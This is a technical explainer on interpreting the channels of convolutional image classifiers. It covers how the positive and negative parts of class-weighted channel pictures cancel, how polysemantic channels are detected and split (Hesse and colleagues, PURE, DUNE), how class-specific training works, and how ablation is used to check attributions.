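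In four convolutional networks, pictures from individual deep channels showed the whole scene but differed in colour, texture and emphasis. Shu then multiplied each picture by the channel's weight for a class and added up the positively and negatively weighted pictures separately. Both sums still showed the object and its background, but when Shu combined them, the result concentrated on the object.

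Concentration here is the share of the picture's energy (its squared pixel values) inside the object's outline. For ConvNeXt-Base on photographs of birds, it was 0.425 for the positive part, 0.425 for the negative part and 0.722 for the combination. The objects covered roughly 40% to 55% of the image, so each part alone was about as concentrated as an even spread of energy. A separate analysis of the same network and dataset gives about 0.82 for the combination, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The combination was more concentrated than either part for all four networks, both on birds and on cats and dogs.

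The explanation splits the picture $V_i$ of each channel into a shared scene *B*, which the channel shows with strength $C_i$, and a remainder $\delta_i$:

$$V_i=C_iB+\delta_i,\qquad \sum_iw_iV_i=B\sum_iw_iC_i+\sum_iw_i\delta_i$$

If the weighted strengths $w_iC_i$ add up to nearly zero, the shared scene cancels out and only the weighted remainders are left. For example, if an image has one object pixel and one background pixel, two channels might have the pictures (5, 4) and (4, 4). The object has 61% of the energy in the first and 50% in the second. Weights of +1 and −1 give the combination (1, 0), which has all of its energy on the object. If every channel showed the scene equally strongly, this cancellation would require the class's positive and negative weights to balance almost exactly.

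The algebra is exact for any choice of *B*, so the argument depends on whether the channel pictures have a large shared component. For each image, Shu measured how much of the pictures' total energy a single component could explain. The average was 77.4% for birds with ConvNeXt-Base and 95.9% for cats and dogs with ResNet-50. The highest values for several kinds of scrambled or random data were 15.2% and 19.7%, respectively. Subtracting the average channel picture reduced the shares to 13.4% and 24.1%, close to the values for scrambled data after the same step. Most of the shared component is therefore close to the average picture.

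Removing the shared component widened the range of cosines between channel pictures from 0.18–0.21 to −0.07–0.67, which fits the idea that shared content hides differences between channels. But if all the cosines between equally strong pictures are near 0.2, a single component can explain only about 20% of their energy. The narrow range therefore matches the preprint's figure of 20.9% for data averaged over images, not the much higher figures for individual images.

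### How much the cancellation result shows

Some of the shared scene may come from the training objective, which rewards channel pictures that add up to the photograph. An easy way to meet this objective is for each picture to resemble the photograph. On the bird images, the structural similarity between the reconstruction and the photograph (1 for identical images) rose from 0.014 to 0.378 with training. In Shu's defence, training can't create new shapes, because it adjusts only scales and offsets, and the energy was already spread widely across the image before training.

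However, adding a mild penalty for widely spread energy made the channel pictures noticeably more concentrated and improved structural similarity on the bird images to 0.472. So how much of the scene a channel appears to carry depends partly on how Shu trains the method.

A last-layer channel contributes its weight times its activation to the logit, but Shu multiplies the weight by a picture already rescaled to a standard strength, so a barely active channel can affect the combined picture as much as a very active one with the same weight. The foreground measurements describe how the class weights combine these pictures, which may not match how the channels combine to produce the logit.

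Shu also removed channels in an experiment on Birman cats. Shu ranked the channels by how much of the energy in each channel's picture fell on the cat's tail in one reference photograph, then removed channels while the network classified all the Birman test images. With 70% of the channels gone, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last and 0.83 when the order was random. The channels that emphasised the tail clearly mattered more than the others. This supports the claim that channel pictures differ in useful ways, but the experiment covers only one body part of one breed and doesn't test whether the background cancels.

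A better test of cancellation would use signed contributions. An analyst could replace the background of a photograph and measure the change in the total positive and total negative contributions to the contrast between two classes. If Shu is right, both totals should change substantially while their sum stays nearly the same. If neither total changes much, the channels were not responding strongly to the background, so there was little to cancel.

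The effect may also be specific to convolutional networks. When Shu repeated the foreground measurement on a vision transformer, using the cat and dog images, combining the positive and negative parts did not concentrate the picture on the object more than both parts did separately.

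## Separating the unrelated classes that share a channel

Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 supports both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The images that activate it most come from both classes, which have no obvious connection. Channels that respond to two or more unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. An analyst can compute this channel's contribution to the "digital clock" logit as accurately as any other channel's, but can't tell from that number alone which of the two patterns the channel responded to in a given photograph.

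A channel can support several classes without being polysemantic. For example, a channel that detects only dog fur can support dozens of breeds. Its output weights can look just like those of channel 1660, with large positive values for more than one class. Activations don't distinguish the two channels either, because each is active on images of every class it supports.

Hesse and colleagues' 2025 paper on polysemantic channels gives two reasons why networks mix unrelated concepts in one channel. A network doesn't have to align its concepts with individual channels, and it may learn more concepts than it has channels, in which case some concepts must share a channel. Sharing is most likely between concepts that rarely appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror. Other channels can then indicate which of the two is in the photograph.

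Contrasting two unrelated classes that share channels would miss the channels they share most evenly. A channel with equal weights to "digital clock" and "cauliflower" contributes nothing to the contrast between them, like the shared key texture in the laptop example, but it could contribute a lot to the contrast between "digital clock" and "wall clock" or between "cauliflower" and "broccoli".

### Comparing what feeds the channel

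If a channel detects the same thing in two classes, the same channels in the layer below should excite it for both, but if it detects unrelated things, different lower channels should excite it. Hesse and colleagues built a test on this idea.

They first look for channels that matter to at least two classes. For each training image of class *t*, they use gradient times activation to compute every channel's contribution to the logit of *t*, and divide channel *k*'s contribution by the total for the layer. Channel *k* is relevant to the class if

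$$\frac{C_k^t(x)}{\sum_i C_i^t(x)}>0.03$$

on more than 75% of the images. With 2,048 channels, an equal share would be about 0.05%, so the threshold is roughly 60 times that.

For each class, they then compute how much each channel *i* in the layer below contributes to channel *k*, and average over the images $X_t$ of that class:

$$v_i^t=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t}\sum_p a_i(p)\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial a_i(p)}$$

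Here $a_i(p)$ is the activation of the lower channel at position *p*, and $A_k$ is the activation of channel *k* summed over all its positions. This gives one list of numbers per class, and channel *k* counts as polysemantic for classes *t* and *s* if the cosine between their lists, $v^t$ and $v^s$, is below 0.5.

In an invented example, a channel receives input from three lower channels, which respond to lit digits, pale florets and small repeated shapes. Their average contributions are (4, 0, 3) on clocks and (0, 4, 3) on cauliflowers. The cosine similarity between the two sets of averages is 9/25 = 0.36, so the channel is classed as polysemantic. For a fur channel on two breeds of dog, the averages might be (4, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so it is classed as a feature the breeds share.

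For channel 1660, the actual cosine between "digital clock" and "cauliflower" is 0.47, so the channel only just counts as polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues chose the cosine cut-off and both relevance thresholds by hand, and recommend adjusting them to suit the application.

Hesse and colleagues explain the choice of 0.5 in the supplement. They took all the pairs of classes that shared a relevant channel and looked up how close the two class names are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. Almost all the pairs with a cosine below 0.5 were far apart in the hierarchy. This is a sensible way to choose the cut-off, but it means the WordNet comparison can't also serve as independent evidence that the test works.

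WordNet distance is also only a stand-in for visual difference. Keyboard keys and roof shingles are far apart in meaning, but both activate the button filters in VGG-16. Unrelated classes can share a real visual feature, so unrelated class names alone don't show that a channel is polysemantic.

The test can wrongly separate related classes. A wheel channel might depend on thin spokes in photographs of bicycles and on dark tyres in photographs of lorries, so the cosine would be low, although most people would say that the channel detects one thing. The test would also miss a channel responding to two unrelated things within a single class, such as a fish and the hands of the angler holding it, because the test averages over the whole class.

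The relevance threshold also misses channels that count against a class. When the correct class has a positive logit, as it usually does, only a positive contribution can exceed 3% of the total. A channel that raises the clock logit and, for an unrelated reason, lowers the cauliflower logit would never become a candidate. The shares are also arbitrary, because they are computed from single logits, which are themselves arbitrary. Using the size of the channel's contribution to the difference between the class's logit and that of a close rival would avoid both problems.

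### Dividing channel 1660

Having found a polysemantic channel, Hesse and colleagues rebuild the network so that separate channels handle the two patterns. They insert an extra layer in which three new channels replace the original:

- The clock channel keeps the original's incoming weights, except those from lower channels that mainly serve cauliflowers.
- The cauliflower channel keeps them all except those from lower channels that mainly serve clocks.
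- The residual channel keeps only the weights from lower channels that don't mainly serve either.

The method treats a lower channel as mainly serving cauliflowers if its average contribution on cauliflowers, multiplied by a number ρ between 0 and 1, is larger than its average contribution on clocks. A smaller ρ requires a larger difference. The method picks the ρ that makes each new channel most active on its own class's training images, relative to the other new channel.

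In the invented example with ρ = 0.5, the lit-digit input goes to the clock channel, the floret input to the cauliflower channel, and the repeated-shape input to all three. The new channels then have these values:

| Photograph | Original channel | Clock channel | Cauliflower channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Cauliflower | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Both new class channels include the repeated-shape input, so their sum counts it twice. The network subtracts the residual to correct this, and 7 + 3 − 3 gives back the original 7. The same subtraction works for every image, so the rebuilt network makes exactly the same predictions. But the cauliflower channel still has a value of 3 on a photograph of a clock, because the method can't separate inputs that serve both classes equally.

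On validation images, the split of channel 1660 looks cleaner than this. One new channel closely follows the original on photographs of clocks and barely responds to cauliflowers, and the other does the reverse. Hesse and colleagues also generated images to activate each channel strongly. The image for the original channel mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks, while the images for the new channels mostly separated them. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image, perhaps because the two channels still share some inputs.

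Hesse and colleagues report measurements for all the polysemantic channels in the layer together, not for channel 1660 alone. Each figure is the new channel's average activation as a percentage of the original's:

| Images | Channel for the first class | Channel for the second class | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

These figures are from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the two negative figures, giving −9% for the first class's channel on images of the second class. Either way, each new channel responds strongly to its own class and slightly negatively to the other. Adding the two class channels and subtracting the residual should give 100%, but the table's rows give 105% and 104%. The difference is too large to be rounding error, and the paper doesn't explain it.

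The split makes the original channel's contributions easier to interpret. Where the ReLU passes the channel's value, each part contributes its own value times the class weight, so an analyst can report how much of the "digital clock" contribution came from clock-like inputs. However, the method divides only the weights of the last convolution, so any mixing from ResNet-50's shortcut remains.

The method also needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time. Hesse and colleagues expect that applying it repeatedly would separate more of them, but they haven't tested this. They suspect that it works better in late layers, where channels correspond more closely to what classes are made of.

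### Sorting images instead of changing the network

*PURE* (2024) describes a method that needs no class labels and does not change the network. It takes the images or image patches that excite a neuron most and uses a partial backward pass to compute how much each lower-layer neuron contributed on each of them. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the images or patches into a chosen number of groups with similar contributions. Each group represents one *circuit*, a set of lower neurons that excite the neuron together, and PURE treats each circuit as a separate "virtual" neuron. In the paper's example, a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes becomes two virtual neurons, one for each.

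This is enough to sort a channel's reference images. It also lets an analyst identify which pattern probably caused a contribution on a new image, by computing that image's lower-layer contributions and finding the nearest group. But a photograph of a dog in a maze would have only one list of lower-layer contributions, somewhere between the two groups, and PURE wouldn't divide the neuron's activation between them. Virtual neurons also don't exist inside the network, so an analyst can't switch one off or directly generate an image that excites it.

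Another drawback of k-means, as Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUNE*, is that the analyst must choose the number of groups in advance. If a neuron detects only fur, k-means with two groups will still produce two, perhaps light fur and dark fur. The analyst can compare the group averages, as Hesse and colleagues compare class averages, before concluding that the neuron is polysemantic.

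### What sparse autoencoders leave out

CODEC applies a sparse autoencoder to contributions, but the more common approach applies one to a layer's activations. The autoencoder replaces the activations with a longer list of learned features, which reconstruct them only approximately.

Bağcı and colleagues measured the error on several image models by putting the reconstruction back into the network. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, had an accuracy of 84.3% with its original activations and between 77.6% and 84.3% with reconstructions from seven kinds of sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder that preserved the most accuracy reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its features were harder to describe than the original neurons, so it had hardly separated anything.

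The loss of accuracy is much smaller in networks that learned from labels. On a vision transformer trained to classify images, every autoencoder kept accuracy within about 0.2 percentage points of the original 85.1%. The loss was under 0.1 points on ConvNeXtV2-Base, the only convolutional network in the comparison, but the autoencoders left 15% to 26% of the variance in its activations unexplained. This missing part matters for attribution even if the network rarely changes its answer, because the features' contributions no longer add up to the logit. An analyst can compute the contribution of the reconstruction error and report it separately.

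Autoencoder features combine many channels, which helps when a concept is spread across a layer but makes them less useful for explaining what one particular channel does. The features can also vary between training runs. Bağcı and colleagues retrained each autoencoder three times on the same data with different starting weights and measured how similar the matched features were. The average similarity ranged from 13% for the simplest design to 87% for one intended to be stable.

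### DUNE

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", combines PURE's search for circuits with an exact division of the weights. For each channel, it collects the positions, across many images, where the channel is most active. At each position, it multiplies every lower channel's activation by its weight to the channel, which gives the lower channel's exact contribution before the ReLU. DUNE then scales each list of contributions to the same length, so that the grouping depends on which lower channels contributed and not on how strongly.

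To group the lists, it uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters, leaves ambiguous cases out and doesn't need a fixed number of groups. Each group becomes a new *subunit*. If a lower channel contributes much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets its whole weight. When several groups clearly lead the rest, their subunits share it equally. If no group or set of groups clearly leads, all the subunits get equal parts. The subunits' weights therefore add up to the original weight:

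$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}w_i^{(g)}=w_i$$

where $w_i^{(g)}$ is the weight from lower channel *i* to subunit *g*, and *G* is the number of subunits. DUNE divides the bias in the same spirit, so the subunits add up exactly to the original channel's value before the ReLU. In the clock and cauliflower example, each subunit gets half of the weight from the repeated-shape channel. On the photograph of a clock, the clock subunit has a value of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and the cauliflower subunit has 1.5, which add up to 7 without a residual channel.

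Bağcı and colleagues used three measures of whether a unit responds to a single concept. Their coherence score is the average similarity, in the network's own representations, of the 100 images that activate a unit most. For the simulation score, they described each unit by one concept, predicted its activation on held-out images from that concept alone, and correlated the predictions with the real activations. They also had three vision-language models choose the more coherent of two grids of top images.

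On DINOv2, DUNE split the neurons into about eight times as many subunits, which raised the coherence score from 36.2 to 64.9 and the simulation score from 10.5 to 34.1. The best autoencoders scored 56.9 and 33.0, and DUNE's lead on the simulation score is only slightly larger than the variation between its runs. When Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights at random instead, the scores were 35.7 and 13.4, so having more units clearly isn't enough to explain the improvement.

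The results for the convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-Base, are much less favourable:

| Units | Rank by the judges | Coherence | Simulation | Accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 6 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.74% | 100% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 86.70% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 2 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.69% | 84.0% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 86.67% | 84.4% |
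| DUNE | 4 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.74% | 100% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 5 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 86.66% | 73.9% |

DUNE has the highest coherence score here, but its simulation score is almost the same as the original channels', possibly because the subunits' strongest responses are coherent while their weaker ones are still mixed. Weak responses matter for attribution because a channel can contribute substantially on a photograph where its response is far below its maximum. On this evidence, DUNE is a good way to sort a convolutional channel's reference images, but not yet a reliable way to explain the channel's contribution on an arbitrary image.

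The coherence score also needs some caution. On DINOv2, two simpler methods that build features directly from groups of activations scored about 80, well above DUNE, but did worse on the simulation score and with the judges. Bağcı and colleagues expected the high coherence scores because these methods build their features in the same space that the coherence score uses to compare images.

DUNE's subunits can be switched off separately. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on a captioning model by trying to remove one object from a caption while keeping the others. At each method's best-balanced setting, switching off DUNE subunits removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. Changing the original neurons gave 55% and 41%, and the best autoencoder gave 53% and 60%. These results support the claim that the subunits are more specific than whole neurons, although the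 test used a captioning model rather than a convolutional classifier.

The number of subunits depends partly on the settings used, so it isn't a reliable count of the concepts a channel detects. HDBSCAN determines the number of groups, but someone must first set the minimum group size. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted either this size or the number of positions to reach the expansion they wanted. In one DINOv2 configuration, DUNE split 673 of the 768 neurons. So many neurons are unlikely to detect entirely unrelated things, so some splits probably separate variations of one concept.

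DUNE also treats each channel separately, so subunits of different channels can duplicate one another. Subunits can be negative, and many are weakly active on most images. Splitting one DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics card. Afterwards, the model ran slightly slower, taking 436 milliseconds per batch of 256 images instead of 374. Bağcı and colleagues limit the method to linear layers and 1 by 1 convolutions, which includes the last convolution in ResNet-50 but not the 3 by 3 button filters in VGG-16. The algebra would also work for those filters, since every convolution is linear before its ReLU, but it would have to handle nine weights for each incoming channel.

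### Training channels to serve one class

These methods all start from a network that has already mixed its concepts, but it is also possible to discourage the mixing during training. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a table of *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that represent how much each channel belongs to each class. In some training passes, the network multiplies every last-layer channel by its gate for the image's correct class and is trained to classify the image from the result. A penalty keeps most gates near zero. The other training passes and the finished network don't use the gates.

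*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assigns each class a cluster of channels. The network learns the probability that each channel belongs to each class and uses these probabilities to switch channels on or off at random. It makes one prediction with all the channels and another with only those left on, and training improves both. When Guo and colleagues used the correct label to choose the cluster, the choice gave away the answer and training quickly reached a trivial solution. They instead draw the class from the network's own first prediction. Liang and colleagues choose gates by the correct label, so their gated passes may leak the answer in the same way.

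Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, assign channels to classes before training starts. Their network, FA-CNN, gives each class its own block of last-layer channels and averages that block to get the class's score. It has no learned output weights, so a last-layer channel can't raise the scores of two classes. Modified shortcuts limit how much each channel can change from one layer to the next, which encourages a channel to keep the same meaning throughout the network.

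The table shows each method's accuracy next to that of standard training. For FA-CNN, the baseline is the better of two ResNets trained in the standard way.

| Method | Dataset | Classes | Ordinary network | Class-specific network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Gates | ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.8% | 67.8% |
| PICNN | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| PICNN | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% |
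| PICNN | TinyImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| FA-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| FA-CNN | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| FA-CNN | Part of ImageNet | 100 | 83.4% | 81.8% |

With ten classes, the gates and PICNN reduce accuracy very little. Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on selectivity also had little effect, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to depend little on how class-selective the channels are. On the larger datasets, the gates and PICNN both reduce accuracy, although both papers claim to preserve it. The size of the gates' effect is also uncertain, because a gated ResNet-18 that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 83.0% accuracy.

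In FA-CNN, by contrast, the fixed blocks were more accurate than an ordinary linear layer on the same network, with 77.0% against 75.3% on CIFAR-100 and 81.8% against 77.5% on the ImageNet subset, when Farvardin and Chapman trained without some common aids to optimisation. Assigning channels to classes therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy at 100 classes. They didn't train FA-CNN with the standard recipe, so it isn't clear whether the remaining gap of one to two points comes from the design or the training.

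Guo and colleagues also report how well the clusters separate the classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PICNN's accuracy was 94.8% with only the chosen class's cluster and 33.3% with all the other channels. The ordinary network's figures were 58.8% and 95.0%, but Guo and colleagues assigned its channels to clusters at random, so these figures don't show how well it would do with the channels that matter most to each class. PICNN's 94.8% may also be inflated, because the network's first prediction helps to choose the cluster for the second.

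### Classes that share parts

Forcing each channel to serve one class is poorly suited to classes that share parts. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a channel that detects snouts can help identify nearly all of them. Such a channel is easy to interpret even though it isn't class-specific. Giving each breed its own snout detector would take up more channels and leave fewer images to train each one.

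The number of channels also limits separation. ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last layer and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the network can't give each class its own channel. Liang and colleagues therefore allow similar classes to share channels. On ImageNet, their gates had an average value of 0.0016, equivalent to about 820 fully open gates across all classes, so at least 150 classes had no fully open gate. The finished network, which ignores the gates, presumably recognises many of these classes with channels that mainly belong to other classes.

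Some sharing persisted even on CIFAR-10. Across 20 gated networks with 64 last-layer channels, each class typically had about six channels to itself, while about four were shared. In misclassified images, Liang and colleagues found that cars activated similar channels to trucks, and ships activated similar channels to planes. They suggest that shared channels cause these mistakes and that separation should help. But cars and trucks both have wheels and windows, and an ordinary network could confuse them for the same reason. The result is a correlation and doesn't show that removing the shared channels would reduce the confusion.

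Class-specific training can also hide opposing evidence. Farvardin and Chapman acknowledge that FA-CNN's maps can't show negative attribution, because every channel either raises a class's score or has no direct connection to it. A round-button channel could belong to "remote control", but the "laptop computer" map wouldn't show that it counts against a laptop. They suggest treating evidence for other classes as evidence against the target. The pairwise contrast does this directly by giving every active "remote control" channel a negative contribution.

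Even a channel that serves only one class can be polysemantic. A "stork" channel might respond to beaks in some photographs and nests in others, and none of these training methods penalises this. To detect it, an analyst would still need to group the channel's reference images by the lower-layer channels that excite it.

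## Checking an attribution by removing channels

If a signed contribution indicates that a channel supports a class, silencing that channel should lower the score for the class. An analyst can check this with an *ablation*, which means overwriting the channel's activations, running the rest of the network as usual and measuring what changes. The result depends on the replacement values, the number of channels removed at once and the score measured.

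Suppose an attribution method finds that a channel responding to stripes supports "zebra" over "sorrel", ImageNet's class for reddish-brown horses. To test this, the analyst takes photographs that played no part in finding the channel and measures the logit of the correct class minus that of its closest rival, before and after removal. These are invented results:

| Photographs | Contrast | Change without the stripe channel | Average change without a random channel of equal activation |
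|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | Zebra minus sorrel | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Sorrels | Sorrel minus zebra | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated classes | Correct class minus closest rival | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Comparing the zebra logit with that of a rival class, "sorrel", helps identify channels that detect hoofed animals in general. Removing such a channel would lower the zebra logit but barely change the difference between the two logits. The logits for unrelated classes show whether the removal has damaged the network more generally.

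The random channels should come from the same layer and be about as active on the zebra photographs as the stripe channel. Most channels in a late layer are nearly inactive on any one photograph, so removing one at random usually does nothing, and almost any active channel would look important by comparison. Repeating the random removal fifty or a hundred times shows how large an effect to expect from removing an active channel. The claim passes this check if removing the stripe channel has a larger effect than nearly all of the random removals.

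In ResNet-50's last layer, contributions to a logit are exact, so setting a single channel to zero can't show that its attribution is wrong. The test is more informative in earlier layers.

### Accuracy, logit or contrast

The two-class laptop example shows how much the choice of score matters. Removing each of its three channels in turn, by setting it to zero, gives these results on the laptop photograph:

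| Removed channel | Laptop logit | Remote-control logit | Laptop minus remote control | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Laptop |
| Round buttons | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Laptop |
| Rectangular keys | 1 | 4 | −3 | Remote control |
| Shared key texture | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Laptop |

Judged by accuracy, only the rectangular keys matter. The laptop logit makes the shared texture look twice as important as the round buttons, and only the contrast ranks them correctly.

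A shift common to all logits can't affect accuracy, but accuracy doesn't reflect any change smaller than the network's margin, which is 1.5 here. The same channel can therefore look necessary on ambiguous photographs and useless on easy ones. Accuracy on a single class can also rise in a damaged network, since one that labels every photograph "laptop" would score 100% on laptops. This is another reason to include photographs of the rival. I would use the contrast as the main measure and report accuracy next to it.

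### Two channels that cover for each other

Removing one channel at a time fails when another channel can do the same job. The simplest example is an output that two channels can each fill on their own:

$$y=\min(1,\;a_1+a_2)$$

Suppose a network's output is $\min(1, a_1+a_2)$, which it can compute with ReLUs as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a_1-a_2)$. On an image where both channels have the value 1, the output is 1. Removing either channel leaves the output at $\min(1,1)=1$, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output. Gradient times activation also gives both channels a score of zero, because the output is saturated and its gradient is zero.

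The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, avoids this by adding the channels one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the output. Whichever channel comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second has no effect. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values sum to the output of 1.

The Shapley value alone doesn't reveal that the channels are redundant, though. The neuron from the section on computing contributions, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$, needs both channels to reach its output of 1. There the first channel adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. Removals tell the two cases apart:

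| Output | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Joint cost minus the two single costs | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

A positive number in the fourth column means that the channels can substitute for each other, and a negative number means that each depends on the other.

A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three, so an analyst has to decide which groups to test. Channels with similar activation maps and contributions of the same sign are sensible candidates.

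A large effect from removing a group of channels doesn't show that every channel in the group matters. If only one of twenty channels is important, removing all twenty looks the same as removing twenty useful channels. Restoring the channels one at a time helps to distinguish these cases. If only one channel is important, only restoring that channel reverses the effect, whereas restoring any one of a set of redundant channels is enough.

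### What to put in the channel's place

The usual replacement is zero or the channel's average over many images. A third option is to *resample*, which means copying the channel's activations from a randomly chosen image. Suppose both channels in the redundant example detect the same object, which appears in half of all images. Each channel is 1 when the object is present and 0 when it is absent, so each averages 0.5. On an image that contains the object, removing both gives:

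| Replacement | New values | Average output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Both values from one random image | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each value from a different random image | Any combination of 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Replacing both channels with their averages seems to have no effect on images of the class, because two half-strength signals together are enough to reach the cap. On images without the object, however, the output rises from 0 to 1, which an analyst who tested only images of the class would miss.

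Published work disagrees about whether replacing a channel's activation with zero or with its average does less damage. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the average because it stops information from flowing through the channel while keeping the mean signal that the next layer receives. Morcos and colleagues found that the average did more damage than zero, and used zero in all their experiments. One plausible reason is that selective channels are inactive on most images. For example, if a channel has the value 5 on one class out of ten and 0 on the rest, replacing it with zero changes its value only on that class, while replacing it with the average, 0.5, also adds a small false signal to every image of the other nine.

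This suggests using zero for channels that are often inactive and, as with baselines, the average for channels that are almost always active. If the two give different results, both are worth reporting. Overwriting the activations is also safer than setting the filter's weights and bias to zero, because batch normalisation after the filter can turn zero into another constant.

### Inputs that never occur in normal use

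Any replacement can give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. Suppose that two channels have equal values on every training image, and that a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2)$. This neuron is always zero during training. Gradient descent changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation, so these weights keep their initial values, and the weight to the zebra logit might happen to be −2. If we set $a_2$ to zero on an image where both channels are 1, the neuron outputs 1 and the zebra logit falls by 2. The second channel now looks like strong evidence for zebras, but the effect comes entirely from a weight that has no effect in the intact network.

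Removing both channels together, or replacing both with their values from the same random image, would keep them equal and the neuron inactive. Neither helps if the chosen channels also have a fixed relationship with channels outside the group. A more general check is to record the range of each later neuron's activation on ordinary images and count how many neurons leave that range after the removal. If many do, the removal has put the network in an unusual state, and the result is weak evidence about how it normally behaves.

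### The dispute over selective units

Some of these choices underlie a disagreement about whether class-selective channels matter. Morcos and colleagues took up the question while studying why some networks generalise better than others. They removed channels in random order and found that networks trained to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best were also more robust to removal than the five that generalised worst.

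They then tested whether removing the most selective units did the most damage. They silenced one unit at a time in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 on the digits and, as mentioned at the start, −0.428 on CIFAR-10. Removing selective channels from the ImageNet network also did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

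In response, Zhou and colleagues repeated the single removals on AlexNet and ResNet-18, using versions trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. They agreed that removing one channel barely affects overall accuracy. In the three AlexNet layers they plotted for scenes, no single removal lowered it by as much as 1 percentage point. But accuracy on the worst-hit class often fell sharply. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

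The accuracy drop in the worst-hit class can mislead, because with enough classes one of them will do badly by chance. Suppose a removal makes 1% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images newly wrong, scattered at random over the 1,000 classes. The average class would lose half an image out of 50, but the worst-hit class would typically lose about four, a drop of 8 points. The Places results are safer because each scene has 200 validation images, so a 10-point drop means losing 20 images. That almost never happens by chance when the average loss is two images or fewer.

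Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing any direction in the layer would have the same effect as removing a channel. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which mixes the channels together, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. The damage was less concentrated on particular classes than when they removed real channels. The class most damaged by removing a real channel was also fairly predictable from the channel's selectivity for each class alone. A simple classifier trained on these selectivities in three networks picked the correct class out of 365 for 38% of the channels in two other networks, which is far better than guessing.

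The two sets of results are compatible because overall accuracy averages the damage over all classes. In a ten-class network, removing a selective channel might lower accuracy on one class by 10 points and leave the others unchanged, which lowers overall accuracy by 1 point. Removing a less selective channel might lower accuracy on every class by 2 points, which lowers overall accuracy by 2. The selective channel does less damage overall but more to a single class, so selectivity can correlate negatively with damage in the paper that measures overall accuracy and positively in the one that measures single-class accuracy.

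Training probably matters as well. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks unless they said otherwise, and found that it made channels less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, removing a single channel did less damage to individual classes. Dropping out whole channels in the last convolutional layer during training reduced this damage much further, but increased it in the layer below.

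Bau and colleagues then went from removing single channels to removing groups chosen for one class at a time. In the ski resort experiment described at the start, removing twenty channels reduced recognition of the class to near chance but barely affected overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar effect by removing channels greedily, choosing at each step the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Averaged over all scene classes, removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. The random channels don't appear to have been matched for activation, so part of that gap may only reflect how active the chosen channels were.

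Greedy removal can also miss relevant channels. In the redundant example, removing either channel alone has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing either at the first step. Later methods avoid this problem by changing many channels at once.

### Learned channel masks

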